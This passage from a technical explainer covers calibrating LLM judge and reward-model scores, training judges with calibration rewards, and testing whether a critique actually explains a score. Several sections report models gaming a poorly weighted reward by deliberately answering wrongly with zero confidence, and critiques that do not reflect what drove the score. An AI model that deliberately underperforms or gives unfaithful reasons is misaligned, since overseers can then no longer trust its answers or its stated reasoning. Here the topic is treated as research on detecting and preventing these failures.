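A developer can also ask the model to write down the probability that its verdict, or the answer it is judging, is correct, instead of reading token probabilities. In the earlier JudgeBench results, GPT-4o had a slightly lower ECE with written probabilities than with token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a larger difference for GPT-5, with an ECE of 0.12 for written probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. A plausible reason is that a model can mention a doubt in its critique and then write 0.7, whereas its verdict must be one of two words, and the critique has usually already determined which one.

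Written probabilities also work with models that don't reveal token probabilities. Gulati and Wunder used a commercial service that returns token probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. But in tests by Afrin and Shihab, one judge failed to produce a usable number up to 21% of the time, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning moved the failure rate between 2% and 11%. On the evidence so far, written probabilities are worth trying first with a capable judge, but they can still be very far off, as with GPT-4o's ECE of 0.393 on JudgeBench.

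### Corrections fitted on labelled answers

A developer can correct any of these scores with a function fitted on labelled examples, without changing the reward model. The common corrections work on the log-odds of the score s, ln(s / (1 − s)), which is 0 when s is 0.5, positive above that and negative below.

| Correction | What it does to a score | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | divides the log-odds by a number T | correct or incorrect, to fit one number |
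| Platt scaling | multiplies the log-odds by a and adds b | correct or incorrect, to fit two numbers |
| Isotonic regression | replaces scores with observed frequencies that never fall as the score rises | correct or incorrect, enough to cover the whole range of scores |
| Quantile matching | replaces a rating with the human rating at the same percentile | human ratings on the same scale |

Platt scaling can be worked out by hand for judge B from the previous section. B's scores of 0.95 and 0.30 should have been 0.8 and 0.4. In log-odds, the correction has to turn 2.944 into 1.386 and −0.847 into −0.405:

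2.944a + b = 1.386

−0.847a + b = −0.405

The solution is a = 0.473 and b = −0.005. If judge B later scores an answer 0.75, the corrected log-odds are 0.473 · 1.099 − 0.005 = 0.514, or a probability of 0.63. With many different scores, no line fits every group exactly, and the fit chooses the line that minimises the log loss.

Here b is almost zero, so temperature scaling with T = 2.1 would give nearly the same scores. But suppose a judge is so lenient that only 40% of the answers it scores 0.7 are correct. Temperature scaling can move 0.7 towards 0.5 but never below it, while Platt scaling can lower it to 0.4 with a negative b.

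Isotonic regression assumes no formula, so it can fit any increasing pattern. Suppose five equally large groups of answers have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the shares that are correct are 20%, 40%, 30%, 60% and 80%. The share falls from the second group to the third, so isotonic regression merges those groups and gives both 0.35. With few labels, it also fits chance variation.

Quantile matching is for ratings. If F_J(j) is the share of the judge's ratings that are j or lower, and F_H is the same for people, the corrected rating is

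g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

For example, a judge gives 10% of answers a 2, 30% a 3, 50% a 4 and 10% a 5. People give 10% a 3, 30% a 4 and 60% a 5. The correction turns 2 into 3, 3 into 4, and both 4 and 5 into 5, which reproduces the human distribution exactly.

Subasic and colleagues at the freelancing company Upwork compared 17 corrections on ratings by four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3. Quantile matching, the method they propose, lowered the median error by 31%, to 0.53 of a point on a five-point scale. It ranked first overall, though one other method had a slightly lower error of 0.52. About 100 to 200 human ratings were enough. For the methods that learn gradually, the median error was about 2% above its final value after 100 ratings and almost equal to it after 200. No correction worked well on BiGGen Bench, a dataset where each question has its own grading criteria. A 4 on one question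 presumably means something different from a 4 on another, so no single conversion suits both.

Correction also made smaller judges more competitive. Averaged over all the methods, it cut the gap in error between the open model GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5 by 84%, to 0.023 points. The gap widened for Qwen3.5-2B, a very small judge, possibly because up to 20% of its outputs were unusable.

Matching the spread of human ratings can conflict with calibration. Quantile matching doesn't depend on which answer got which human rating, so shuffling the human ratings among the answers wouldn't change the correction. If answers with a corrected score of 4 need to average 4 among human raters, a developer should instead replace each of the judge's ratings with the predicted average human rating for answers that received it.

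### Why a correction cannot repair the ranking

Temperature scaling never changes the order of two scores, and neither does Platt scaling if a is positive. Suppose judge B gives a wrong answer 0.95 and a correct answer to the same prompt 0.60. The Platt correction above turns these into 0.80 and 0.55. The wrong answer still scores higher, so best-of-N selection would still pick it. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing correction leaves AUROC unchanged, as it did for judge B. Isotonic regression can create ties but cannot put the correct answer ahead.

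Correcting scores separately for law and algebra could change whether a legal answer scores higher than an algebra answer. Two answers to the same prompt would keep their order because they get the same correction.

A correction also can't restore differences between answers that a single critique has erased. If a reward model gives 0.99 to every answer it accepts, and 80% of those answers are correct, the best correction gives them all 0.8, which is calibrated but doesn't show which answers are doubtful. Averaging the scores from several critiques can separate the answers and even change their order, so it makes sense to average first and fit the correction to the averages. The number of critiques then has to stay the same, because an average over eight is less extreme than a single score and needs a different correction.

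### Using a correction in another domain

In September 2026 Afrin and Shihab published an audit of corrections fitted on one kind of task and used on another. Thirteen judges gave written probabilities that answers were correct in eight domains, including school maths, programming and summaries. Each domain had 40 answers by a small language model. The researchers fitted corrections on 24 answers from one domain and tested them on 24 from another, for 1,176 transfers. For comparison, they fitted corrections on 16 labelled answers from the new domain.

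The table covers the 448 main transfers, with eight judges of up to 7 billion parameters. The last column is the share of transfers in which correction worsened the Brier score.

| Correction | Labels from | Average Brier score | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt | one other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic | one other domain | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature | one other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
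| Temperature | the seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt | the new domain, 16 answers | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature | the new domain, 16 answers | 0.243 | 9% |

Calibrating with 16 labels from the target domain worked better than using 24 from another domain, and slightly better than using labels from all seven other domains combined. Temperature scaling transferred between domains better than Platt scaling, probably because Platt scaling's intercept, b, reflects how many answers were correct in the original domain. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope, a, was below 0.01, so the correction gave every answer almost the same score, roughly the original domain's share of correct answers.

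Even the best average in the table, 0.243, is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5, so most of the improvement probably came from making these judges less confident.

Platt scaling fitted on another domain did more harm to better judges. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it made the scores worse in 55% of transfers and raised the average Brier score from 0.299 to 0.317. Fitting it on 16 answers from the new domain instead lowered the average to 0.181. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score rose from 0.232 to 0.284 with scaling fitted on another domain and fell to 0.180 with scaling fitted on the new one. The result for better judges rests on this one model. Because the test sets had 24 answers, only averages over many transfers are informative.

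For a team without labels, the difference in accuracy between two domains is a poor predictor of whether a transfer is safe. Its correlation with the harm from Platt scaling was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones did not help either, because the questions in different domains had almost nothing in common. A statistical test designed to reject bad transfers caught 13% of them with 1,024 labels per domain.

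No method can guarantee calibration in a new domain without labels or further assumptions. To see why, suppose every answer in the new domain gets the same score, and consider two cases, one where 25% of the answers are correct and one where 75% are. Without labels, no procedure can distinguish the two cases, so it has to output the same probability in both, and that probability is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

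A correction fitted on other domains can also disrupt decisions that depend on a fixed threshold. When Afrin and Shihab accepted every answer that scored at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains improved the average Brier score but cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%.

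## Training the model to give calibrated scores

Fitted corrections leave the reward model unchanged. Developers can instead train the model to give calibrated scores, but rewarding it only for correct verdicts does not achieve this, because the reward does not depend on its confidence. A model that accepts a correct answer receives +1 whether its confidence was 0.51 or 0.99. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is also the same at either confidence.

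When the score is the probability of a verdict token, this reward also pushes the score to an extreme, just as DeepSeek-GRM's rule for single answers favours a score of 1 over 0.6. Suppose 70% of answers of a certain kind are correct, and the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9. With a reward of 1 or 0, the average reward is 0.7 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No", so training keeps raising the probability of "Yes". *SanSi* (2026), a paper on models that choose among listed options, prevents this by subtracting the model's probability for its choice from the reward. The average reward is then 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for "Yes" and 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 for "No", so training lowers the probability of "Yes". Once that probability reaches 0.7, both averages are zero and training stops lowering it.

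### Proper scoring rules as rewards

The subtraction in *SanSi* has the same effect, on average, as training on the Brier score. For a probability that the model writes as text, the reward can simply be the negative of the squared error. If the true chance is 0.7, the average costs are:

- for stating 0.7: 0.7 · 0.3² + 0.3 · 0.7² = 0.21
- for stating 0.5: 0.25
- for stating 1.0: 0.3 · 1² = 0.30

The log loss can also serve as a reward. The penalty for giving a probability of 0.99 to a claim that turns out false is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log loss. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses both as rewards for judges. Its judge takes two answers, reasons if asked to, and outputs the probability that people prefer the second.

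Reinforcement learning isn't always necessary. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the label is known, a developer can minimise the Brier score directly and reach the same optimum without the noise that sampling adds. A reward model that writes critiques can learn its final score this way, but the critique is sampled text, so improving it still requires reinforcement learning or good examples.

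Both methods address the problem that writing a critique pushes the score close to 0 or 1. When the model writes that an answer contains an error, the score with the lowest expected penalty is the fraction of such answers that are actually correct. If one in five of these critiques is mistaken, that score is 0.2, however confidently the critique is worded.

### RLCR

The best-known method with a Brier reward is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to answer a question, discuss how sure it was, and write its confidence q. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

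reward = a − (q − a)²

The model rates its own answers, so it is not a reward model. If the reward were only the Brier term, the model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, while an answer with a 70% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 70% would lose 0.21 on average. The extra point for a correct answer prevents this. A model that states its true chance p of being correct receives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and state its true chance.

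The argument holds only if the penalty is bounded. If the log loss replaces the Brier term, a model that has a 50% chance of being correct and reports 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. This is worse than the 0 it would earn by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward by considering users with different risk tolerances. Suppose each user acts on an answer only if q is above their threshold t, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If acting on a correct answer gives a reward of 2(1 − t) and acting on a wrong one gives −2t, the average over all users is exactly the RLCR reward.

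Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. A model rewarded only for correct answers had an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37. The model trained with RLCR had an accuracy of 62.1% and an ECE of 0.03. Most of the improvement came from matching the overall level of confidence to the accuracy, rather than from separating correct answers from incorrect ones. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would have scored 0.24.

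The experiment included one reward model, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained with ordinary supervised learning to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. It wrote no critiques. Its ECE on the same questions was 0.07, and on maths it separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR did better on six datasets from other domains, with a Brier score of 0.21 against 0.27.

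Discussing uncertainty improved calibration less than the reward did. When the team told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding a discussion to the model rewarded only for correct answers lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Judging someone else's answer

A reward model that states the probability that someone else's answer is correct cannot improve its calibration by making the answer worse. If such answers are correct 70% of the time, its Brier penalty averages at least 0.21 unless it gets better information about the answer, perhaps from a better critique. The Brier reward therefore does not need an extra point for correctness here, and the log loss is also safe.

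If a judge states its confidence in its own verdict, it can lower its Brier penalty by choosing a bad answer. Suppose it has to pick the best of four answers, where one has a 40% chance of being the best and another is obviously bad. With only a Brier penalty, picking the first with confidence 0.4 gives an average penalty of 0.24, while picking the bad one with confidence 0 gives no penalty. With two answers, the verdicts "A" at 0.9 and "B" at 0.1 get the same penalty, so the reward doesn't favour the correct one. Adding a point for a correct verdict, as in RLCR, fixes both cases. *Judging with Confidence* avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a particular answer is better.

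### The judge in the Indic model

The most direct example of a critiquing reward model with a calibration reward comes from the company Gnani.AI. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, built a judge from Gemma 4 26B-A4B to train a model for Indian languages. The judge reads two answers, reasons about them, and gives a helpfulness score for each and a ranking that cannot be a tie. It learns by GRPO, with these rewards:

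- +4 if the ranking favours the same answer as the label
- a penalty of 1.2 · H(error in the ranking) + 0.6 · [H(error in the first score) + H(error in the second score)]
- −0.5 if the scores and the ranking contradict each other
- −8 if a program cannot read the verdict

H is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and linearly with large ones. The total for a readable verdict stays between −6 and 4, apart from a later adjustment, so any readable verdict scores higher than an unreadable one. With the standard form of the loss, a judgment that favours the right answer earns 4 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 2.8 if all three numbers are off by one point, and −0.05 if all three are off by two. J1's reward, by contrast, depended only on the order of the scores.

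Raj and colleagues removed the step in GRPO that divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because in 78% of groups every sampled judgment favoured the same answer. Suppose eight judgments are all correct, and four receive a reward of 3.9 while four receive 3.8. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.05 would give advantages of +1 and −1, the same as in a group where four correct verdicts receive 4 and four wrong ones receive 0. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.05 in the first group and ±2 in the second. The judge can still learn from a unanimous group through the calibration term, whereas a reward for the verdict alone would give every judgment in that group an advantage of zero.

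The later adjustment rewards the judge for giving each ranking about as often as it appears in the labels. During training, the share of rankings that would have to change to match the labels' distribution fell from 33% to 8%, with no loss of accuracy.

Raj and colleagues use "calibration" to mean closeness to the label scores, and they report no test of it against human ratings. Google's Gemini Flash labeled the Indian-language examples, which make up 72.4% of the training data, so the judge learned largely to match another model's scores. The headline result is for accuracy on RM-Bench, where the judge scored 90.8 and a reward model with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3. But if the four subject areas count equally, the judge averages 87.5 and the other model 87.3, so the two are about level.

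### Regression on human ratings

Training a judge to write the correct digit treats every wrong digit alike. If people rated an answer 4, two judges that give "4" the same probability have the same loss, even if one puts the rest on "5" and the other puts it on "1". *TRACT* (2025) trains judges to write their reasoning first, then uses the squared error between the mean of the score distribution and the human rating. If the mean for that answer is 3.6, the loss is (3.6 − 4)² = 0.16. Average squared error is lowest when the judge predicts the average rating, so this loss trains the judge towards calibration.

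*TRACT* trains the judge in two stages. In the second, the judge learns from reasoning it wrote itself, much as in Critique-out-Loud. Across two models and four datasets, *TRACT* did better than earlier methods trained on the same data.

*REAL* (2026) adds reinforcement learning so that the judge can learn which reasoning leads to better scores. Let ŝ(c) be the mean score after critique c, and y the human rating. The expected loss is the average of (ŝ(c) − y)² over the critiques that the judge might write. One part of its gradient makes critiques that lead to a small error more likely, and the other moves ŝ(c) towards y. If the human rating is 3 and two critiques lead to mean scores of 3.6 and 3.1, training favours the second critique and lowers both means. It favours the second critique just as much if that critique is false.

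### Predicting the spread of ratings

A model can also learn the whole distribution of ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares predicted distributions with repeated human ratings from 0 to 4. The predicted distributions were closer to the human ones than single-number predictions were, and they more often had several peaks when annotators disagreed.

Most datasets have only one rating per item, so they don't show how much people disagree. *Z-Reward* (2026), which scores generated images, trains a large model to reason and then give a probability for each rating. A smaller model learns to predict the same distribution without writing out any reasoning. Because there is usually one human rating per image, the distribution mainly reflects the model's uncertainty between neighbouring ratings, and may not match how different people's ratings of the image would vary.

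*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model by ordinal regression, a method for predicting ordered ratings, and finds it well calibrated on pairs from RM-Bench. However, it applied Platt scaling to the score differences before measuring calibration, so the result doesn't show that training alone was enough to calibrate the model.

### A trained readout in place of a written number

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) identifies two drawbacks of training a model to write its confidence. First, random variation in the number lowers the expected reward. If a model should write 0.7 but writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half, its expected Brier penalty rises by 0.01, which is the variance of the numbers it writes. Training therefore encourages the model to settle on one number for each situation. Second, because the number is sampled, the training algorithm gets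 only a reward for each attempt, with no direct gradient towards a better number.

Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and computes the confidence from the model's raw outputs for them:

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)) = σ(z_H − z_L)

Training minimises (c − t)² directly. The target t is the average of the answer's own label and the share of correct answers in its group. For example, if the model gets a question right 60% of the time, a correct answer to it has a target of 0.8. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer and the discussion of uncertainty. Answers whose outcomes differ most from c get more weight.

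In one run on maths, CREDO had an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. RLCR, starting from the same model, Qwen3-8B, averaged an ECE of 0.159 and an AUROC of 0.831 over three runs. Fan and colleagues also recomputed RLCR's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the digits, instead of from the digits it wrote. These finer-grained scores improved ranking, raising AUROC to 0.852, but didn't improve ECE, so calibration still has to come from training.

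These models again rate their own answers, and the paper leaves graded reward models to future work. CREDO's step of averaging the label with the group's mean would have to change for a reward model that writes several critiques of one answer. The critiques all share that answer's label, so the averaging would have no effect. Some trained readouts do judge other models' answers. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, for example, has a trained head but writes no critique.

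### Collapse onto a few numbers

Models that state their confidence tend to use only a few values. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that, before any reinforcement learning, three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. This is hard to correct with training because the model only gets feedback on numbers it writes. They prove that the training signal for each number is proportional to the probability that the model writes it. If a model writes "0.95" 99% of the time, the signals for all the numbers add up to at most 0.02, however wrong 0.95 is.

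CalibSFT broadens the model's range of confidence scores before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between its label (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the question's success rate. If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, a correct answer gets 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. Fine-tuning uses the same number of answers for each target value. The model learns confidence from all of these answers but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. Starting from CalibSFT reduced ECE and raised AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. For RLCR on maths, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

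*RewardVerse* (2026) found similar patterns in six reward models that rate videos. Two gave mostly low scores, two gave mostly high ones, and the fifth's scores clustered tightly around several values. Only the sixth used the scale broadly, and its scores still differed from human ratings.

### When the calibration term is too heavy

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the loophole in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) with different rewards for its answers and its confidence in them. The table gives accuracy on a version of the multi-paragraph questions, split by difficulty, and on the easiest part of a maths dataset.

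| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness − log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness − 0.19 × log loss | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

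With a Brier weight of 2, a model that states its true chance p of being correct gets an average reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which gets a reward of 0. Accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, and models sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The theory allows Brier weights up to 1, but a weight of 2 did no harm on another maths dataset.

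The theory isn't sufficient either, since a mixture of Brier and log penalties that should have been safe cut accuracy on the maths problems in the table to 33%. Tan, Lin and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the models' errors mostly shifted towards whichever kind was penalised less. A developer who plans to accept answers without reading them might prefer a reward that makes scores err on the low side.

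RLCR has also had mixed results outside the original study. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) retrained three models with it. The next table compares RLCR with a reward for correctness alone in four studies. All the models were trained on maths and rated their own answers. The test sets differ, so results can only be compared within a row.

| Study and starting model | Accuracy on maths | ECE on maths | ECE in other domains |
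|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.48 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.53 → 0.28 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.32 → 0.23 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.52 → 0.31 |

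RLCR lowered ECE in every row, but accuracy usually fell a little, and in one case by more than seven points. The proof describes the best possible strategy, which a model may not find in limited training. When a reward model scores fixed answers, calibration training can't make those answers worse. Heavy calibration terms could still make its verdicts worse if the same weights produce both the verdicts and the scores, though none of these comparisons tests that.

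### Weak transfer

RLCR's expected calibration error was between 0.20 and 0.31 in other domains, far above the 0.03 that Damani and colleagues reached on familiar questions. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports worse calibration for an RLCR model trained mainly on maths, which answered 38% of graduate-level science questions correctly but stated an average confidence of about 94%.

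One proposed method uses a small trained network, called a probe, to read the model's confidence from its internal state at several points in the reasoning. The reward grows with the gap in confidence between points from which the model usually reaches the right answer and points from which it usually doesn't. On maths, the method had an ECE of 0.091, compared with 0.189 for RLCR. But a probe on the original model, trained without this reward, already had an ECE of 0.101, so most of the improvement over RLCR seems to come from using a probe. On the science questions, the method had an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.562 for RLCR.

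Lee and Lee still have the model write its confidence as a number, but for its reasoning as well as its answer. The reward penalises a wrong answer more if the model gave its reasoning high confidence, and gives a correct answer less if the two numbers differ. This lowered ECE in other domains to between 0.16 and 0.19 and recovered some of the lost accuracy. For Llama-8B, accuracy on maths rose from RLCR's 52.1% to 56.7%, still below the 59.5% from rewarding correctness alone. CalibSFT also lowered RLCR's ECE outside maths, from 0.31 to 0.18. An error of that size is still too large for a fixed acceptance threshold, so a score trained this way needs checking against labels from the new domain, just as a fitted correction does.

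## Testing whether the critique explains the score

A reward model can give a calibrated score and write a critique that had no part in producing it. To find out, a developer has to ask three separate questions:

- Truth: are the critique's claims about the answer correct?
- Fit: does the score follow from the critique, so that someone who read only the critique would expect roughly that score?
- Influence: did the reasons in the critique cause the score?

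A reviewer can check whether a critique is true by comparing it with the answer, and whether it fits the score by comparing it with the score, but testing whether it influenced the score takes an experiment on the model. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes valid reasoning, which is correct, from faithful reasoning, which reflects what the model relied on.

In this invented example, a critique does well on truth and fit but fails on influence. A reward model reads a solution to 3x + 6 = 21 that correctly reaches 3x = 15, then concludes that x = 6 and ends with the marker "# Answer". The critique points out that 15 divided by 3 is 5, and the model gives a score of 0.04. The claim is true and the score fits it. But if someone deletes the marker and leaves the error in place, the model writes the same critique and gives 0.91. The marker caused the low score, though the original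 critique gives no sign of this. In the training data, the marker mostly followed wrong solutions, much as it does in RewardBench's maths pairs.

### How the score can bypass the critique

An explanation written after the verdict cannot have caused it. Critiquing reward models use the opposite order, which allows the critique to influence the score but doesn't guarantee it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the process with a formula. For a prompt x, answers A and B, critique c and verdict v,

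P(c, v | x, A, B) = P(c | x, A, B) · P(v | x, A, B, c)

The last factor depends on the two answers as well as on the critique. The readout can therefore produce a verdict from the answers alone, and outcome-only training gives a correct verdict the same reward whether or not it depends on the critique. The verdict may even be fixed before the model starts to write. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that language models often keep producing reasoning long after their answer is fixed.

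Earlier results suggest that real reward models' scores depend partly on their critiques. The Critique-out-Loud head must use the critiques to some extent, since its accuracy depended on who wrote the ones it was trained on. But in the DeepSeek team's version, the head's scores hardly changed when the critiques differed.

A score that bypasses the critique and draws directly on the answer can be more accurate, because rechecking the answer can overrule a false critique. But it is harder to test whether the critique explains such a score. Suppose the model notices a division error while reading the answer, and this leads it both to lower the score and to write a critique naming the error. The critique gives the real reason for the score, even though deleting the critique would not change it. A developer therefore needs to edit the critique to measure how much the score depends on its text,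 and also edit the answer to test whether the stated reason affects the score.

Developers could keep the readout from bypassing the critique by giving it no other input. Every difference between scores would then have to come from the critique's text, but not necessarily from the reasons in it. The part of the model that writes the critique still reads the answer, and it can convey a verdict through tone, length or the number of objections. Suppose the critique of the equation says "This solution is deeply flawed. 15 divided by 3 is 5." If someone replaces the second sentence with "It could show more steps" and the score stays at 0.04, the readout was relying on "deeply flawed" and not on the stated error.

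Rewriting the critique as a neutral list of claims would remove much of its tone. Li and colleagues use a prompt that splits a critique into single claims, supports each with an exact quotation, and leaves out bare verdicts. The prompt deliberately keeps vague praise, so a developer who wants to block tone would also have to remove that praise. The scores would probably be less accurate, because a readout given only the claims cannot use anything the model detected but didn't write, and cannot identify false claims.

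### Deleting or editing a claim

The most direct test of influence changes one claim and leaves everything else alone:

1. Record the critique and the score for an answer.
2. Split the critique into single claims.
3. Delete or reverse one claim, along with any later sentence that repeats it or draws a verdict from it.
4. Put the edited critique in place of the original and compute the score again.
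5. Do the same with a harmless edit of similar size, such as a rewording, for comparison.

Step 3 has to cover the later sentences because a remaining "so the answer is incorrect" could keep the score low on its own. In the cable example, the critique's figure for the two services before the discount was $20. If that figure is changed to $10, the answer of $42 becomes correct under the critique, so the score should rise well above 0.0015. If it doesn't, the readout either redid the arithmetic from the problem or didn't use the claim.

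Comparing log-odds is better than comparing raw scores because scores after a critique are often close to 0 or 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 looks small, but in log-odds it is as large as a fall from 0.80 to 0.43.

A cruder version of the test removes the whole explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that were told to give only a verdict. On hard comparisons, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or improved slightly. Those strong judges evidently don't need the explanation to reach stable verdicts. This is only weak evidence that the explanation has no influence when they do write one, because a model may reach its verdict differently when it writes an explanation.

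### Swapping critiques between answers

Another test exchanges the critiques of two answers to the same prompt. In this invented example, each row is an answer and each column is the critique that the readout receives with it:

| | Critique of A | Critique of B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With their own critiques, A leads B by 0.5. Giving A the critique of B lowers its score by 0.1, and giving B the critique of A raises its score by 0.1. Changing the answer and keeping the critique moves the score by 0.4. About a fifth of the gap, 0.1 out of 0.5, therefore passes through the critique, and the rest bypasses it. (In log-odds the share is 22%.)

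Real swaps rarely come out so evenly, so it makes sense to average the two changes. Let s(A, b) be the score of answer A with the critique of B, and so on:

part through the critique = ½ · [s(A, a) − s(A, b) + s(B, a) − s(B, b)]

part from the answer = ½ · [s(A, a) − s(B, a) + s(A, b) − s(B, b)]

The two parts always add up to the full gap, s(A, a) − s(B, b). *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) measures the same two paths for models that answer questions. The paper adds a hint to the prompt and lets p be the probability of the hinted answer. The direct effect is the change in p when the hint is added but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change in p when the original prompt is kept but the reasoning is taken from the hinted prompt. With answer B in the table as the starting point, the direct effect is 0.4 and the indirect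 effect is 0.1.

A serious objection to swapping critiques is that the swapped text is unlike anything the model saw in training. For example, a critique of A may discuss a fourth step that B doesn't have. Such a critique might not affect the readout even though normal ones affect it strongly, or the mismatch itself might lower the score.

The best response is to use only critiques the model itself writes for that answer. A developer can sample several critiques of the same answer and compare the scores. Since the answer doesn't change, only the text can explain the differences, and random sampling assigns the texts much as a randomised trial assigns treatments. In the earlier example with eight critiques, the score was 0.99 after six of them and 0.02 after the other two, so the text had a very strong influence. If all eight scores had been between 0.74 and 0.76, it would have had almost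 none. This method doesn't work if every sample reports the same fault, and it can't separate the effect of a claim from that of its tone. In those cases, the next best test is to make small edits to a critique and compare their effect with that of a harmless edit.

The choice of edit can greatly change the result. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured how much less likely a model's original answer became after they disturbed one step of its reasoning. For Qwen3-8B on school maths, replacing a step with an irrelevant fact and letting the model continue made the answer about 1.8 times less likely. Replacing the step but keeping the later steps fixed made it 1.5 times less likely, and cutting off the reasoning at that point made it 32 times less likely. Later steps often repeat the replaced step's content, which hides its influence. Cutting off the reasoning also removes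 the final calculation, but it avoids having the model read an edited sentence. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, even cutting made the answer only 1.2 times less likely, so the reasoning mattered little there by any of the three measures.

### Changing the answer

A developer can also hold the critique fixed and change the answer. When someone corrects x = 6 to x = 5 but leaves the critique that reports the error, the score stays low if it depends on the critique and rises if it depends directly on the answer. Changing a feature that the critique never mentions, such as the "# Answer" marker, is even more informative, because any resulting change in the score comes from something the critique left out.

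*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a different test to check whether a stated reason affects a reward model's score. It adds the feature named in an explanation to the lower-scoring answer, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and rescores both with the same reward model. For example, if the explanation credits the higher-scoring answer's worked example, removing that example should lower the answer's score, and adding one to the other answer should raise its score. This test can confirm a reason even if the score doesn't depend on the written explanation.

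The edit must change only the property being tested. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) has a model rewrite scientific sentences to claim more than their evidence supports. The model must keep the facts and register the same and the length close to the original. Without these rules, a judge might respond to the added length instead of the exaggeration.

Judges can fail to respond correctly to a change in a response even when the intended change is large. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one model wrote two responses to each conversation, one to satisfy a stated criterion and one to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged them separately. Its verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of 493 pairs, changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and stayed the same in 44.4%. If a judge reacts this unreliably to a criterion, a critique that cites the criterion is a poor explanation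 of its verdict. This result covers only one small judge, and a stronger one would presumably do better.

### Predicting the score from the critique

To test whether the critique fits the score, a developer gives the critique to a second reader, a person or a model, who doesn't see the answer and has to predict the score. The developer first has to remove bare verdicts such as "so the answer is incorrect", which would make the task trivial. It helps to compare the predictions with those of a reader who sees only the prompt, because hard questions tend to get lower scores whatever the critique contains.

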